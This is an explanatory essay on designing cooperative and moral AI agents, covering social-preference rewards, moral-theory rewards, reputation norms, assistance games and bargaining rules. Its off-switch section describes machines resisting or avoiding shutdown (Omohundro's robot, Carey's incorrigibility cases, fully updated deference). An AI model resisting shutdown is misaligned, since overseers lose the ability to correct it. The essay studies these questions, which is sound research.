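In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward, then becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than predicted. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each situation, with later rewards weighted by the discount factor. The designer writes the reward function, which assigns the rewards, and so decides what the agent learns to pursue. If the rewards are only the agent's own payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, the agent usually learns to defect.

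Designers can also make an agent's reward depend on other agents' payoffs. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. Kelley and Thibaut distinguished the "given matrix" of payoffs in a game's rules from the "effective matrix" that a player acts on, which also reflects how the player feels about the other's payoff. Researchers can only estimate a person's effective matrix, but they can set a learning agent's directly through its reward function.

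### Two ways to change the game

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal results, a motive they called inequity aversion. For two players, their formula is

utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far one is ahead oneself).

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the α term as a crude model of envy and the β term as a crude model of guilt. An agent that defects against a cooperator finishes 5 ahead, so it values that outcome at 5 − 5β. At β = 0.4 this falls to 3, the value of mutual cooperation. Above 0.4, the prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because it gives both players 1 and neither any cause for guilt.

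Envy makes cooperation harder in the stag hunt. If β is 0.6 and there is no envy, an agent does better by cooperating when it thinks its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Raising α to 1 lowers the value of cooperating with a defector from 0 to −5, so the agent needs to be about 86 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate.

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a different motive. Their *homo moralis* gives some weight to its actual payoff and some to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, a thought that also lies behind the Kantian equilibrium used in some theories of fair agreement. In the notation of *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020), its utility is

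(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the payoff for playing x against y, and k is the agent's degree of morality, between 0 and 1. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, which is less than 3 once k exceeds one half. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3k, which is more than 1 once k exceeds one third. Above one half, cooperation is therefore the best choice against either move. Between one third and one half, the agent is playing Chicken.

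| Outcome for the agent | Actual payoff | Inequity aversion, α = 1, β = 0.6 | Homo moralis, k = 0.4 | Homo moralis, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | 5 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | −5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The Homo moralis formula does not include the other player's payoff, so the agent is less kind than it can appear. It is also easy to exploit. At k = 0.6, it keeps cooperating with a defector and gets an actual payoff of 0 each time.

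Alger and Weibull argued in 2013 that evolution can still favour such agents if they meet their own type often enough. Suppose an agent of a rare type meets its own type with probability s and the common type otherwise. A rare cooperator among defectors averages 3s, which exceeds the defectors' 1 when s is above one third. A rare defector among cooperators averages s + 5(1 − s), which is less than the cooperators' 3 when s is above one half. These are the same thresholds as for k, and in Alger and Weibull's theory the degree of morality that evolution favours equals s. A machine that mostly deals with strangers would have a low s, so a designer who gave it a high k would give its competitors an advantage.

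*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* proposes a variant in which an agent takes the action that would be best if everyone took it, unless switching to another would raise its own payoff by more than a certain factor. Any combination of moves in the prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium, depending on how greedy each player is.

### Guilt and envy in an orchard

In these formulas an agent only has to pick one of two moves. Hughes and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested whether the same motives would help agents that also had to learn how to cooperate. They trained groups of five in two simple video games, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, waste builds up in the water supply, and apples stop growing when too much accumulates. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean, and the others can collect apples in the meantime. In Harvest,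 apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and an area that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

Agents that learned only from their own rewards did badly in both games. Guilt solved this problem in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, where envy worked much better. A single envious agent among the five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for staying in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive.

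Envy produced order, but the group lost a great deal to fines. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained nothing from doing so. Even if envy sometimes protects an orchard, it is a worrying motive to give a powerful machine.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that the guilty agents were "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when nearly every agent had it. An agent without guilt could keep collecting apples while the guilty ones cleaned up.

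The best results came with a guilt weight of 0.05, far below the 0.4 needed in the prisoner's dilemma. The two weights are not comparable, because an agent in the orchard is penalised at every step for as long as its recent lead lasts. If a lead fades by 3 per cent a step, the penalties for being one apple ahead of everyone add up to about 1.7, more than the reward for the apple.

Delaying the penalty eliminated its benefit. Agents that learn by trial and error find it hard to connect an apple eaten now with an empty orchard much later, and the guilt penalty gave them an early warning. Part of the improvement therefore came from making up for the agents' poor foresight, and it is unclear how much guilt would help an agent that could plan.

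The method also requires every agent to see the others' rewards, which machines with different owners might well keep private. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses social preferences that don't depend on seeing other agents' rewards.

### Altruists who work for a few

McKee and colleagues used another motive, social value orientation, which psychologists use to describe how people like to divide things between themselves and others. They expressed it as an angle. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and a penalty for missing it:

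utility = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|.

The angle does not depend on how much there is to divide. One apple each and a hundred apples each both give 45°, so an agent with that target prefers the hundred only because it gets more apples itself. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also gives 45°.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the average total reward and how equally the agents shared it, from 0 (one agent got everything) to 1 (equal shares).

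| Population | Harvest: reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic agents produced a lot but shared it unequally. Their reward functions favoured leaving the apples for others, but some agents still had to eat them. Most of the population ended up doing the work while a few agents specialised in collecting the rewards, even though none had a selfish target.

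McKee and colleagues concluded that agents do better in diverse populations. In Harvest, the median reward was 27.8 in diverse populations and 15.8 in uniform ones; in Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2. But these comparisons pool populations with different average angles. They trained both kinds of population at only one average, 45°, where diversity brought a modest gain in Harvest and almost none in Cleanup. They did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the diverse population's good results there may come from the average rather than the diversity.

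In the two varied populations that the researchers examined closely, the motive affected behaviour as expected: agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, although they generally acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) followed up the idea that differences in motive lead to useful differences in behaviour, since an agent that has only met partners like itself may miss a chance to cooperate with a stranger.

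### Rewards modelled on moral theories

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi based reward functions on different moral theories, in a form they acknowledged was very simplified. They trained each pairing of agents by Q-learning for 10,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. For comparison, they included a selfish agent that learned from its own payoff. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1.

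| Agent | Its reward in each round | Runs in which the selfish agent exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | 100% |
| Deontological (duty-based) | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 | 100% |
| Equality | 1 if the payoffs are equal, less if they are not | 0% |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating with anyone, otherwise 0 | 100% |
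| Mixed | Equality and kindness in equal parts | 100% |

The four exploited agents always cooperated with one another. The kind agent predictably cooperated with a defector too. The utilitarian agent did so because the total payoff was 5, compared with 4 from mutual defection. The deontological agent's failure is more interesting because its reward was supposed to represent conditional cooperation. The reward punished it for betraying a cooperator but gave it no reason to defect against a defector. Danielson's conditional cooperator not only cooperated with cooperators but also defected against defectors, which protected it from exploitation.

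The equality agent protected itself against the selfish agent by defecting, which gives both the same payoff. But two equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time, and an equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. With much longer training, it learned to cooperate fully with them.

The selfish agent was less dangerous in other games. In Chicken, it exploited the four vulnerable types in just over half of the runs. In the stag hunt, it did so in at most 43 per cent, because a selfish hunter also gets its highest payoff from cooperating.

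One possible remedy is to let agents choose their partners, so decent agents can avoid cheats. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tried this with populations of 16 agents. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types, including four types with antisocial rewards, such as a reward for defecting. The agents could see everyone's last move before choosing a partner.

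When deontological agents were in the majority, they tended to choose the most aggressive partners, who then exploited them. Their reward was based on a rule against betraying cooperators, which an agent cannot break if it never meets one. These agents did very well by their own reward but had the lowest actual payoffs of any type, and their choices raised the antisocial agents' payoffs.

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70 per cent cooperation by the end, compared with 60 per cent in those with a deontological majority. But selfish agents in the utilitarian and kind populations still mostly defected. Selfish agents cooperated most among equality agents, close to 40 per cent of the time, probably because equality agents are harder to exploit. Researchers have since applied moral rewards of this kind to language models.

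### Reputation and its outsiders

Indirect reciprocity is another way for agents to treat cheats differently. Agents help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, so a cheat loses help even from agents it has never met. How well this works depends largely on the social norm, the rule observers use to assign reputations.

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a donation game in which one agent decides whether to pay 1 so that another receives 5. The four norms below are well known in this field. Each assigns the donor a new reputation according to what it did and to whom:

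| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Under image scoring, which seems the most natural norm, an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation. This discourages refusals, so cheats prosper. In the model, cooperation collapsed when agents applied image scoring within their own group, but it remained stable under simple standing and stern judging, which both excuse a justified refusal.

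Smit and Santos divided the population into a majority of 90 per cent and a minority of 10 per cent. Both the agents' strategies and the norms could differ for insiders and outsiders. They then checked which of the 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group were stable. If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a minority that always defects does not prevent cooperation within the majority. Some biased norms support a stable society in which majority members help only one another and minority members never help anyone. Cooperation is common in such a society because most meetings are between majority members, but the minority gets almost none of the benefit.

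Stability does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. In simulations with 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners, several norms that were fair and cooperative in theory gave worse results, even when the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper lost. Stern judging held up well, but when help was worth less, its success depended on how many agents started as cooperators.

This is the best protection against exploitation in any of these experiments, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that agents agree on each other's reputations, that mistakes are rare, that the norm comes from outside the model, and that every agent benefits from the others' help.

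### A payoff that only the human knows

Every reward function above contains numbers that somebody has to choose, such as how much guilt an agent should feel. *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2018) proposes getting these numbers from experiments with people. In its example, the first player can take $10 for each player or trust the second. If trusted, the second either takes $25 and leaves the first $15, or takes $40 and leaves the first nothing. Of the 46 second players who were trusted, 31 shared.

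Wang and colleagues calculated that being trustworthy was worth about $7 to the second player, but their calculation counts this value even when the first player did not trust the second. A second player who shares after being trusted gives up $15, so most of those who shared presumably valued sharing at $15 or more. The number a designer would put into the machine therefore depends heavily on the model used to calculate it.

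In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, described what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each possible payoff, then revises the probabilities as it observes what the human does.

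The players face a problem of information rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither can gain at the other's expense. The human may therefore do better by teaching the machine than by doing the task in the usual way. For example, someone who wants the machine to learn which rooms matter most might visit several of them, even if cleaning the nearest would be quicker.

The same four researchers applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it was sure of its goal. Suppose instead that a machine is considering an act that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human veto it by switching it off. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

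0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

If the human vetoes the act exactly when it would be harmful, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine therefore does better by leaving the decision to the human. The difference of 4.8 is the expected harm that the veto prevents. The machine defers because the human shares its objective and has information that it lacks, not because a rule requires it to.

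This conclusion depends on the human's judgement. Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability a, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6a − 4.8(1 − a), which is more than 1.2 if a is above about 0.56. A person only slightly better than a coin toss would be good enough. But the required accuracy rises quickly as the machine becomes more confident that the act is good:

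| Machine's probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Accuracy at which waiting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 99% |

In the last row, even a perfect human adds only 0.12, so a small loss from waiting would be enough to make the machine act alone. The model also assumes that the human understands the proposal and that the machine does not manipulate the answer. Above all, it assumes that designers have made the machine's payoff the same as the human's, which is most of what people hoped to achieve by keeping an off switch.

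### Disputes over the off switch

Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell examined human error further in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). A robot that always obeys will carry out mistaken orders, so one that works out what people want can serve them better by sometimes disobeying, provided it has the right model of them. If the model leaves out something they care about, disobedience can leave them worse off.

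In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which an error in the payoffs the machine considers possible removes its reason to follow a shutdown command. A machine that is wrongly convinced that an act is good learns nothing from the human's attempt to stop it. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, for example that one small part of the system works as intended, rather than on the designers having described human values correctly.

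Yudkowsky raised a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers while it expects to learn something from us. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong. Russell's answer in *Human Compatible* (2019) is roughly that a machine with correct conclusions would not need switching off, and that designers should keep its initial beliefs broad enough not to rule out the truth. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a designer would have to be confident that a list of everything people might value has no important gaps. Designers would want an off switch mainly in case they had made that kind of mistake.

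A machine may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, including Russell, models a human and a machine that see different things. The best plan for the pair sometimes has the machine act without waiting for the human's decision, because the human lacks facts that the machine has and would veto good acts. The machine then avoids shutdown for the human's benefit, but the human would find it hard to distinguish this from a machine avoiding shutdown for its own benefit.

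For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) reported progress on a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which a machine helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed. This is good evidence that the method can produce useful help, but the experiment did not test whether a capable machine would accept shutdown.

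The players in an assistance game with several humans no longer all share one payoff. Suppose Ann would gain 4 from one act and Ben would gain 6 from another, and the machine can do only one. If it maximises the sum, it chooses Ben's. Ann could change the result by behaving as if her act were worth 10 to her, and Ben could respond likewise. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues discussed this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). They drew on results in voting theory which imply that people will often have a reason to misrepresent what they want. They also examined a partial remedy, in which people have to reveal their preferences through choices that affect their own payoffs, so that a misleading choice reduces their payoff.

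Giving everyone their own machine doesn't remove the conflict. If Ann and Ben each have a perfectly loyal assistant, the two assistants can still face a prisoner's dilemma on their behalf. They could escape it by binding themselves to an agreement, but they would first have to settle on which one.

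## 2017 to 2025: rules for what a fair agreement is

Ann's and Ben's assistants might both be willing to cooperate and still disagree about the terms. Suppose they can agree on X, worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Ben; Y, worth 6 and 4.5; or Z, worth 5 and 4.8. Without an agreement, Ann and Ben each get 0, and game theorists call this pair of payoffs, (0, 0), the disagreement point. Both people do better under any of the three outcomes than under no agreement, so a willingness to cooperate isn't enough to choose among the three.

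One rule is to choose the largest total. John Nash proposed choosing the largest product of gains, with each gain measured from the disagreement point. The maximin rule chooses the outcome whose worst-off party gets the most. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, starts from the most that each party could hope for, which is 10 for Ann and 4.8 for Ben. A party's relative concession is the share of that hoped-for gain that it gives up:

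relative concession = (best possible payoff − actual payoff) / (best possible payoff − disagreement payoff).

At Y, Ann gives up 4 out of 10 and Ben 0.3 out of 4.8, so their concessions are 0.40 and about 0.06. The rule selects the outcome whose largest concession is smallest. Bold type marks each rule's choice:

| Outcome (Ann, Ben) | Total | Product of gains | Lowest payoff | Largest relative concession |
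|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (10, 2) | **12** | 20 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Y (6, 4.5) | 10.5 | **27** | 4.5 | **0.40** |
| Z (5, 4.8) | 9.8 | 24 | **4.8** | 0.50 |

(Nash also let the parties agree on a lottery between outcomes. Here they would choose Y with a probability of 85 per cent and X otherwise, but the sums are easier to follow without lotteries.)

Nash defended his rule by arguing that no other rule meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* sets out. The parties never settle for an outcome when another would be better for all of them. Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Measuring a party's payoffs on a different scale does not change which outcome the rule selects, and neither does removing an outcome that the parties would not have chosen.

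Gauthier's rule fails the last condition. Suppose somebody adds a fourth outcome, worth 0.5 to Ann and 20 to Ben. Nash's rule still selects Y, but Gauthier's now selects Z, because Ben can now hope for 20 and every compromise counts as a larger sacrifice for him. An assistant that bargained under Gauthier's rule would therefore have a reason to think up extravagant options.

The condition about scales matters more for machines. The theory provides no basis for treating a payoff of 1 for Ann as equal to a payoff of 1 for Ben. Ben's preferences are described equally well if all his payoffs are multiplied by ten. Nash's and Gauthier's choices then stay at Y, but the largest total moves from X to Z and the maximin choice moves from Z to X. A designer who wants to use the largest-total or maximin rule must therefore first decide how Ann's payoffs compare with Ben's. People make such comparisons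 all the time, and a machine could use money or years of life as a rough substitute. Nash's rule doesn't need the comparison, but without it the rule can't take account of Ben's greater need for the money.

### How threats enter

If Ann would instead get 4 without an agreement, and Ben still 0, the products of gains become 6 × 2 = 12 for X, 2 × 4.5 = 9 for Y and 1 × 4.8 = 4.8 for Z. Nash's and Gauthier's choices both move to X. The outcomes are the same as before, but Ann has less to lose if the talks fail, so she gets better terms.

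She might have less to lose because she has savings, or because she can take what she wants from Ben by force. Nash's formula doesn't distinguish between the two. In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the first to derive a social contract from Nash's theory, imagined two neighbours with thin walls and the same free hour each evening. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the jazz trumpet. In the usual version of the numbers, the evenings are worth:

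| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |

If they can't agree, both play. Suppose Luke gets a share s of the evenings and Matthew gets the rest. Compared with both playing, Luke gains 3 + 3s and Matthew gains 8 − 7s. The product of their gains is largest when s is 1/14, so Matthew plays on thirteen evenings out of fourteen. If failing to agree meant silence instead, the gains would be 2 + 3s and 9 − 7s, and Luke's share would rise to 13/42, or about 31 per cent. Matthew does so well in the original case because he prefers both playing to silence, while Luke has the opposite preference. John Rawls objected that dividing things by strength of threat isn't a conception of justice.

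Gauthier saw the difficulty and ruled that nobody may bring to the bargain anything they gained by making another party worse off. Ann may count her savings but not what she took from Ben. That seems fair, but it weakens the appeal to self-interest, because if Ann can simply take things, she has no obvious reason to bargain as if she couldn't.

The total and maximin rules ignore the disagreement point, which causes the opposite problem. If Ann could get 5.5 on her own, the maximin rule would still select Z, which gives her 5, so she would do better to walk away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates contractarians such as Gauthier, whose parties bargain for their own interests, from contractualists such as Rawls and John Harsanyi, whose parties choose under constraints that keep the choice unbiased. Harsanyi imagined someone with an equal chance of being anyone. Someone with an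 even chance of being Ann or Ben would get an average of 6 from X, 5.25 from Y and 4.9 from Z, and so would choose X, which has the largest total. Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society should instead make the worst position as good as possible, which leads to maximin. Under either rule, a real Ann knows that she is Ann, so something other than self-interest has to make her comply.

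### Correcting the players' preferences

Bargaining rules compare only outcomes, but people also care how the parties reached them, and especially whether one betrayed the other. In *An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games*, Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) tried to build this concern into a solution concept, which is a rule for working out what the players will or should do. Perfect information means that the players see every earlier move, as in chess.

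Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a trust game in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The first player has $100 and can hand over $0, $50 or $100. The experimenter triples this amount and gives it to the second player, who can return any multiple of $100 that he can afford. If both players care only about money, he returns nothing, so she hands over nothing. In experiments, however, people usually give money in both roles.

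The method solves the game, corrects the players' preferences in the light of the solution, and solves it again. After each round, the second player wants the first to get at least what she would have got in the previous solution, unless this would leave him with less than he would have got. Followed through, the description gives these steps:

| Round | What the second player now wants for her | What she hands over | What he returns | Final sums (hers, his) |
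|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in particular | $0 | $0 | $100, $0 |
| 2 | At least $100 | $50 | $100 | $150, $50 |
| 3 | At least $150 | $100 | $200 | $200, $100 |

A fourth round changes nothing. Both players do better with each round before that, and the result is also Nash's solution if the disagreement point is the first round's outcome. The exact sums depend on the coarse increments of $50 and $100. If he could return any amount, in the second round he would have to give back only what she handed over.

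Making the second player more generous would not have the same effect. An altruist who weighs the first player's money against his own would value a given pair of final sums equally whether or not she had trusted him. In the corrected game, he owes her something because she could have kept her $100.

Conitzer and colleagues acknowledged that the method covers only two-player games with perfect information, and that a game tree may omit morally important facts. In one of their examples, a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill another. The tree is symmetrical, although many people think killing is worse than letting die. They suggested marking one action at each decision as the passive one. Accounting for what people deserve might require a further addition, particularly if it depends on events before the game began.

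They also considered training a machine on human moral judgments about many dilemmas, each described by features such as who was at fault. One of those features could be the verdict of an ethical solution concept. They argued that such a machine might have better morals than any individual, because combining many people's views would cancel out individual mistakes.

### Worst-off first on the road

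The American philosopher Derek Leben thought that human judgments were poor training material. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), he pointed out that many people in history were raised to approve of slavery, torture and genocide. Averaging people's judgments removes individual mistakes but preserves those that a whole society shares. Leben proposed that engineers instead work on the problem that moral judgment evolved to solve, which he took to be cooperation among self-interested organisms. He compared this to building a bridge, where some designs are better than others regardless of anyone's traditions, and argued that the best design for cooperation is maximin.

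The prisoner's dilemma shows part of the appeal of the maximin rule, which picks the outcome that is best for the worst-off player. With the standard payoffs, maximin and maximising the total both favour mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. If the payoff for betraying a cooperator rises from 5 to 7, and the cooperator still gets 0, betrayal produces a total of 7 and mutual cooperation a total of 6. A machine that maximised the total would then have one player exploit the other. Under maximin, the players would still cooperate, because the worst-off player gets 3 that way and 0 or 1 otherwise.

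Leben applied the rule to cases where a self-driving car will harm somebody whatever it does. Suppose the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each option, and that anyone not listed is safe. The figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Option | Chance of survival | Worst-off person's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bridge | Stay in lane | One pedestrian, 0% | 0% | 1 |
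| Narrow bridge | Swerve | Three passengers, 65% each | 65% | 1.05 |
| Bus stop | Stay in lane | One cyclist, 20% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Bus stop | Swerve | Five people waiting, 25% each | 25% | 3.75 |

On the bridge, minimising expected deaths means killing the pedestrian for certain, while maximin spreads the risk among the passengers, which many people would find fairer. At the bus stop, maximin requires the car to swerve into five people, because each of them has a slightly better chance of surviving than the cyclist. This raises the worst-off person's chance of survival by five percentage points, but about three more people die on average.

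It is hard to see why self-interested people would agree to this. If the six people at the bus stop didn't know which position they would be in, and each position was equally likely, each would have a 13 per cent chance of dying if the car stayed in its lane and a 63 per cent chance if it swerved. Rawls thought his parties would be cautious partly because they didn't know the probabilities, but the car has estimates of them and can count the people at risk. A different difficulty is that somebody buying the car knows they will usually be the passenger, and would prefer a car that stays in its lane on the bridge. A regulator could impose the rule on everyone, but the buyer would then be complying because of the regulator.

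A more general objection is that these dilemmas start too late. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, raised it against the Moral Machine, a large online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), he argued that the car should have slowed down when the road narrowed, while it could still avoid both outcomes. Learner drivers know to slow down if a ball rolls into the road, since a child may follow it. A dilemma could still arise if the brakes failed, but Kuipers is right that a designer who models only the last second will work on choosing victims instead of avoiding the choice.

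### Asking what everyone should do

Loke wanted delivery robots and self-driving cars to cooperate first, and proposed that they should ask, "what strategy (action) would I want *all* of us to play (take)?" He took the question from the economist John Roemer, who loosely based it on Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could will everyone to follow. In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would prefer that everyone changed their action in the same way. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an example, because if everybody switched to defecting, each would get 1 instead of 3. Unlike the related *homo moralis*, a player here gives no weight to its actual payoff.

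Loke's question and his rule of cooperating first lead to the same choice in the ordinary stag hunt, but not when a hare is worth more than half a stag. In that case, robots that follow the rule will hunt the stag together and do worse than if each had caught a hare. Robots that ask the question will each hunt a hare. Loke noted that robots can also reach different answers to the question when each has its own version of the payoffs.

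*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* describes several situations where the question doesn't help. In one, two robots approach each other on a pavement, and each would accept everyone keeping left or everyone keeping right. If one picks left and the other right, they block each other. Choosing at random works half the time with two robots, but five robots all choose the same side only one time in sixteen.

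It gets worse if the robots want different things. In a game that Roemer adapted, two players choose between B and S:

| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses B** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses S** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

The first player would like everyone to choose S, and the second would like everyone to choose B. If each acts on that answer, both get 1, but each would get at least 2 if they both chose S or both chose B. They could toss a coin and both follow the result, which would give each of them 2.5 on average. That is a sensible agreement, but they need a way to share the coin toss, and Loke's question alone doesn't provide one.

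Sometimes the players should not all do the same thing. In a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, each of twenty people can send in their name for a prize, but wins only if nobody else does. Nobody wins if they all send their names or if none of them do. The best common strategy is for each to send a name with a probability of 1 in 20. Each then has a 1.9 per cent chance of winning, and about 62 per cent of the time nobody wins. Drawing lots beforehand to choose who sends a name would give each a 5 per cent chance and always produce a winner. Twenty robots that want the same charging point face much the same problem.

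Finding the best common strategy can also take a great deal of computing. The later version of *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* proves that this problem is NP-hard when players may randomise, even with two players in symmetrical positions. No known method is therefore fast for every large game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty doesn't matter for small games, such as one in which a robot has five possible actions.

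Whether two agents take "the same action" depends on how one describes the actions. Two robots at a doorway can't both go first, but they can both follow the rule that the one on the right goes first. Somebody has to choose the description, and that choice can favour one party.

The philosopher Jon Elster called Kantian reasoning a form of magical thinking, because the player acts as if its own choice could make others choose the same way. This criticism seems fair for people dealing with strangers, but it is weaker for a fleet of robots that run the same program, since they will choose alike in identical situations. Robots from different makers may choose differently. Loke suggested that cities could certify robots as cooperative before allowing them on the streets, and that robots could download local rules of cooperation. Certification would keep out some of the robots that exploit cooperative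 ones, although he doubted that any test could cover every situation.

### When the game leaves out trust

Asking the right question doesn't help a robot that models the situation as the wrong game. Kuipers argued that a badly specified model can be especially harmful because it may recommend exploiting the people who have made themselves vulnerable by cooperating. His example is the original prisoner's dilemma. If one prisoner testifies and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves four years. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both testify, they serve three years each. A model that counts only years in jail recommends that each prisoner testify, so both serve three years.

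Kuipers's repair is to add 1 to a player's payoff for staying silent and subtract 1 for testifying, to represent the player's demonstrated trustworthiness:

| The player's choice and the partner's | Years in jail only | With trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, partner silent | −1 | 0 |
| Testifies, partner silent | 0 | −1 |
| Silent, partner testifies | −4 | −3 |
| Testifies, partner testifies | −3 | −4 |

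Staying silent is now better whatever the partner does. Some critics objected that this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Kuipers replied that this was his point, because a model has probably left something out if its recommended choice is plainly worse than an available alternative. Other critics wanted models to include only objective quantities such as money or jail time. Kuipers answered that a poker program would play badly if it ignored how readily its opponents bluff, and that judging a partner's trustworthiness is a similar skill.

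Game theorists can accept all of this without changing their theory, since a payoff can represent whatever an agent cares about. Kuipers grants this in principle in his earlier article *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, but objects that sophisticated payoffs are difficult to implement, so designers typically use the agent's own expected reward. He also distrusted the usual alternative of deriving cooperation from repeated play, because the result changes when the number of rounds is finite and because real life seldom repeats the same game.

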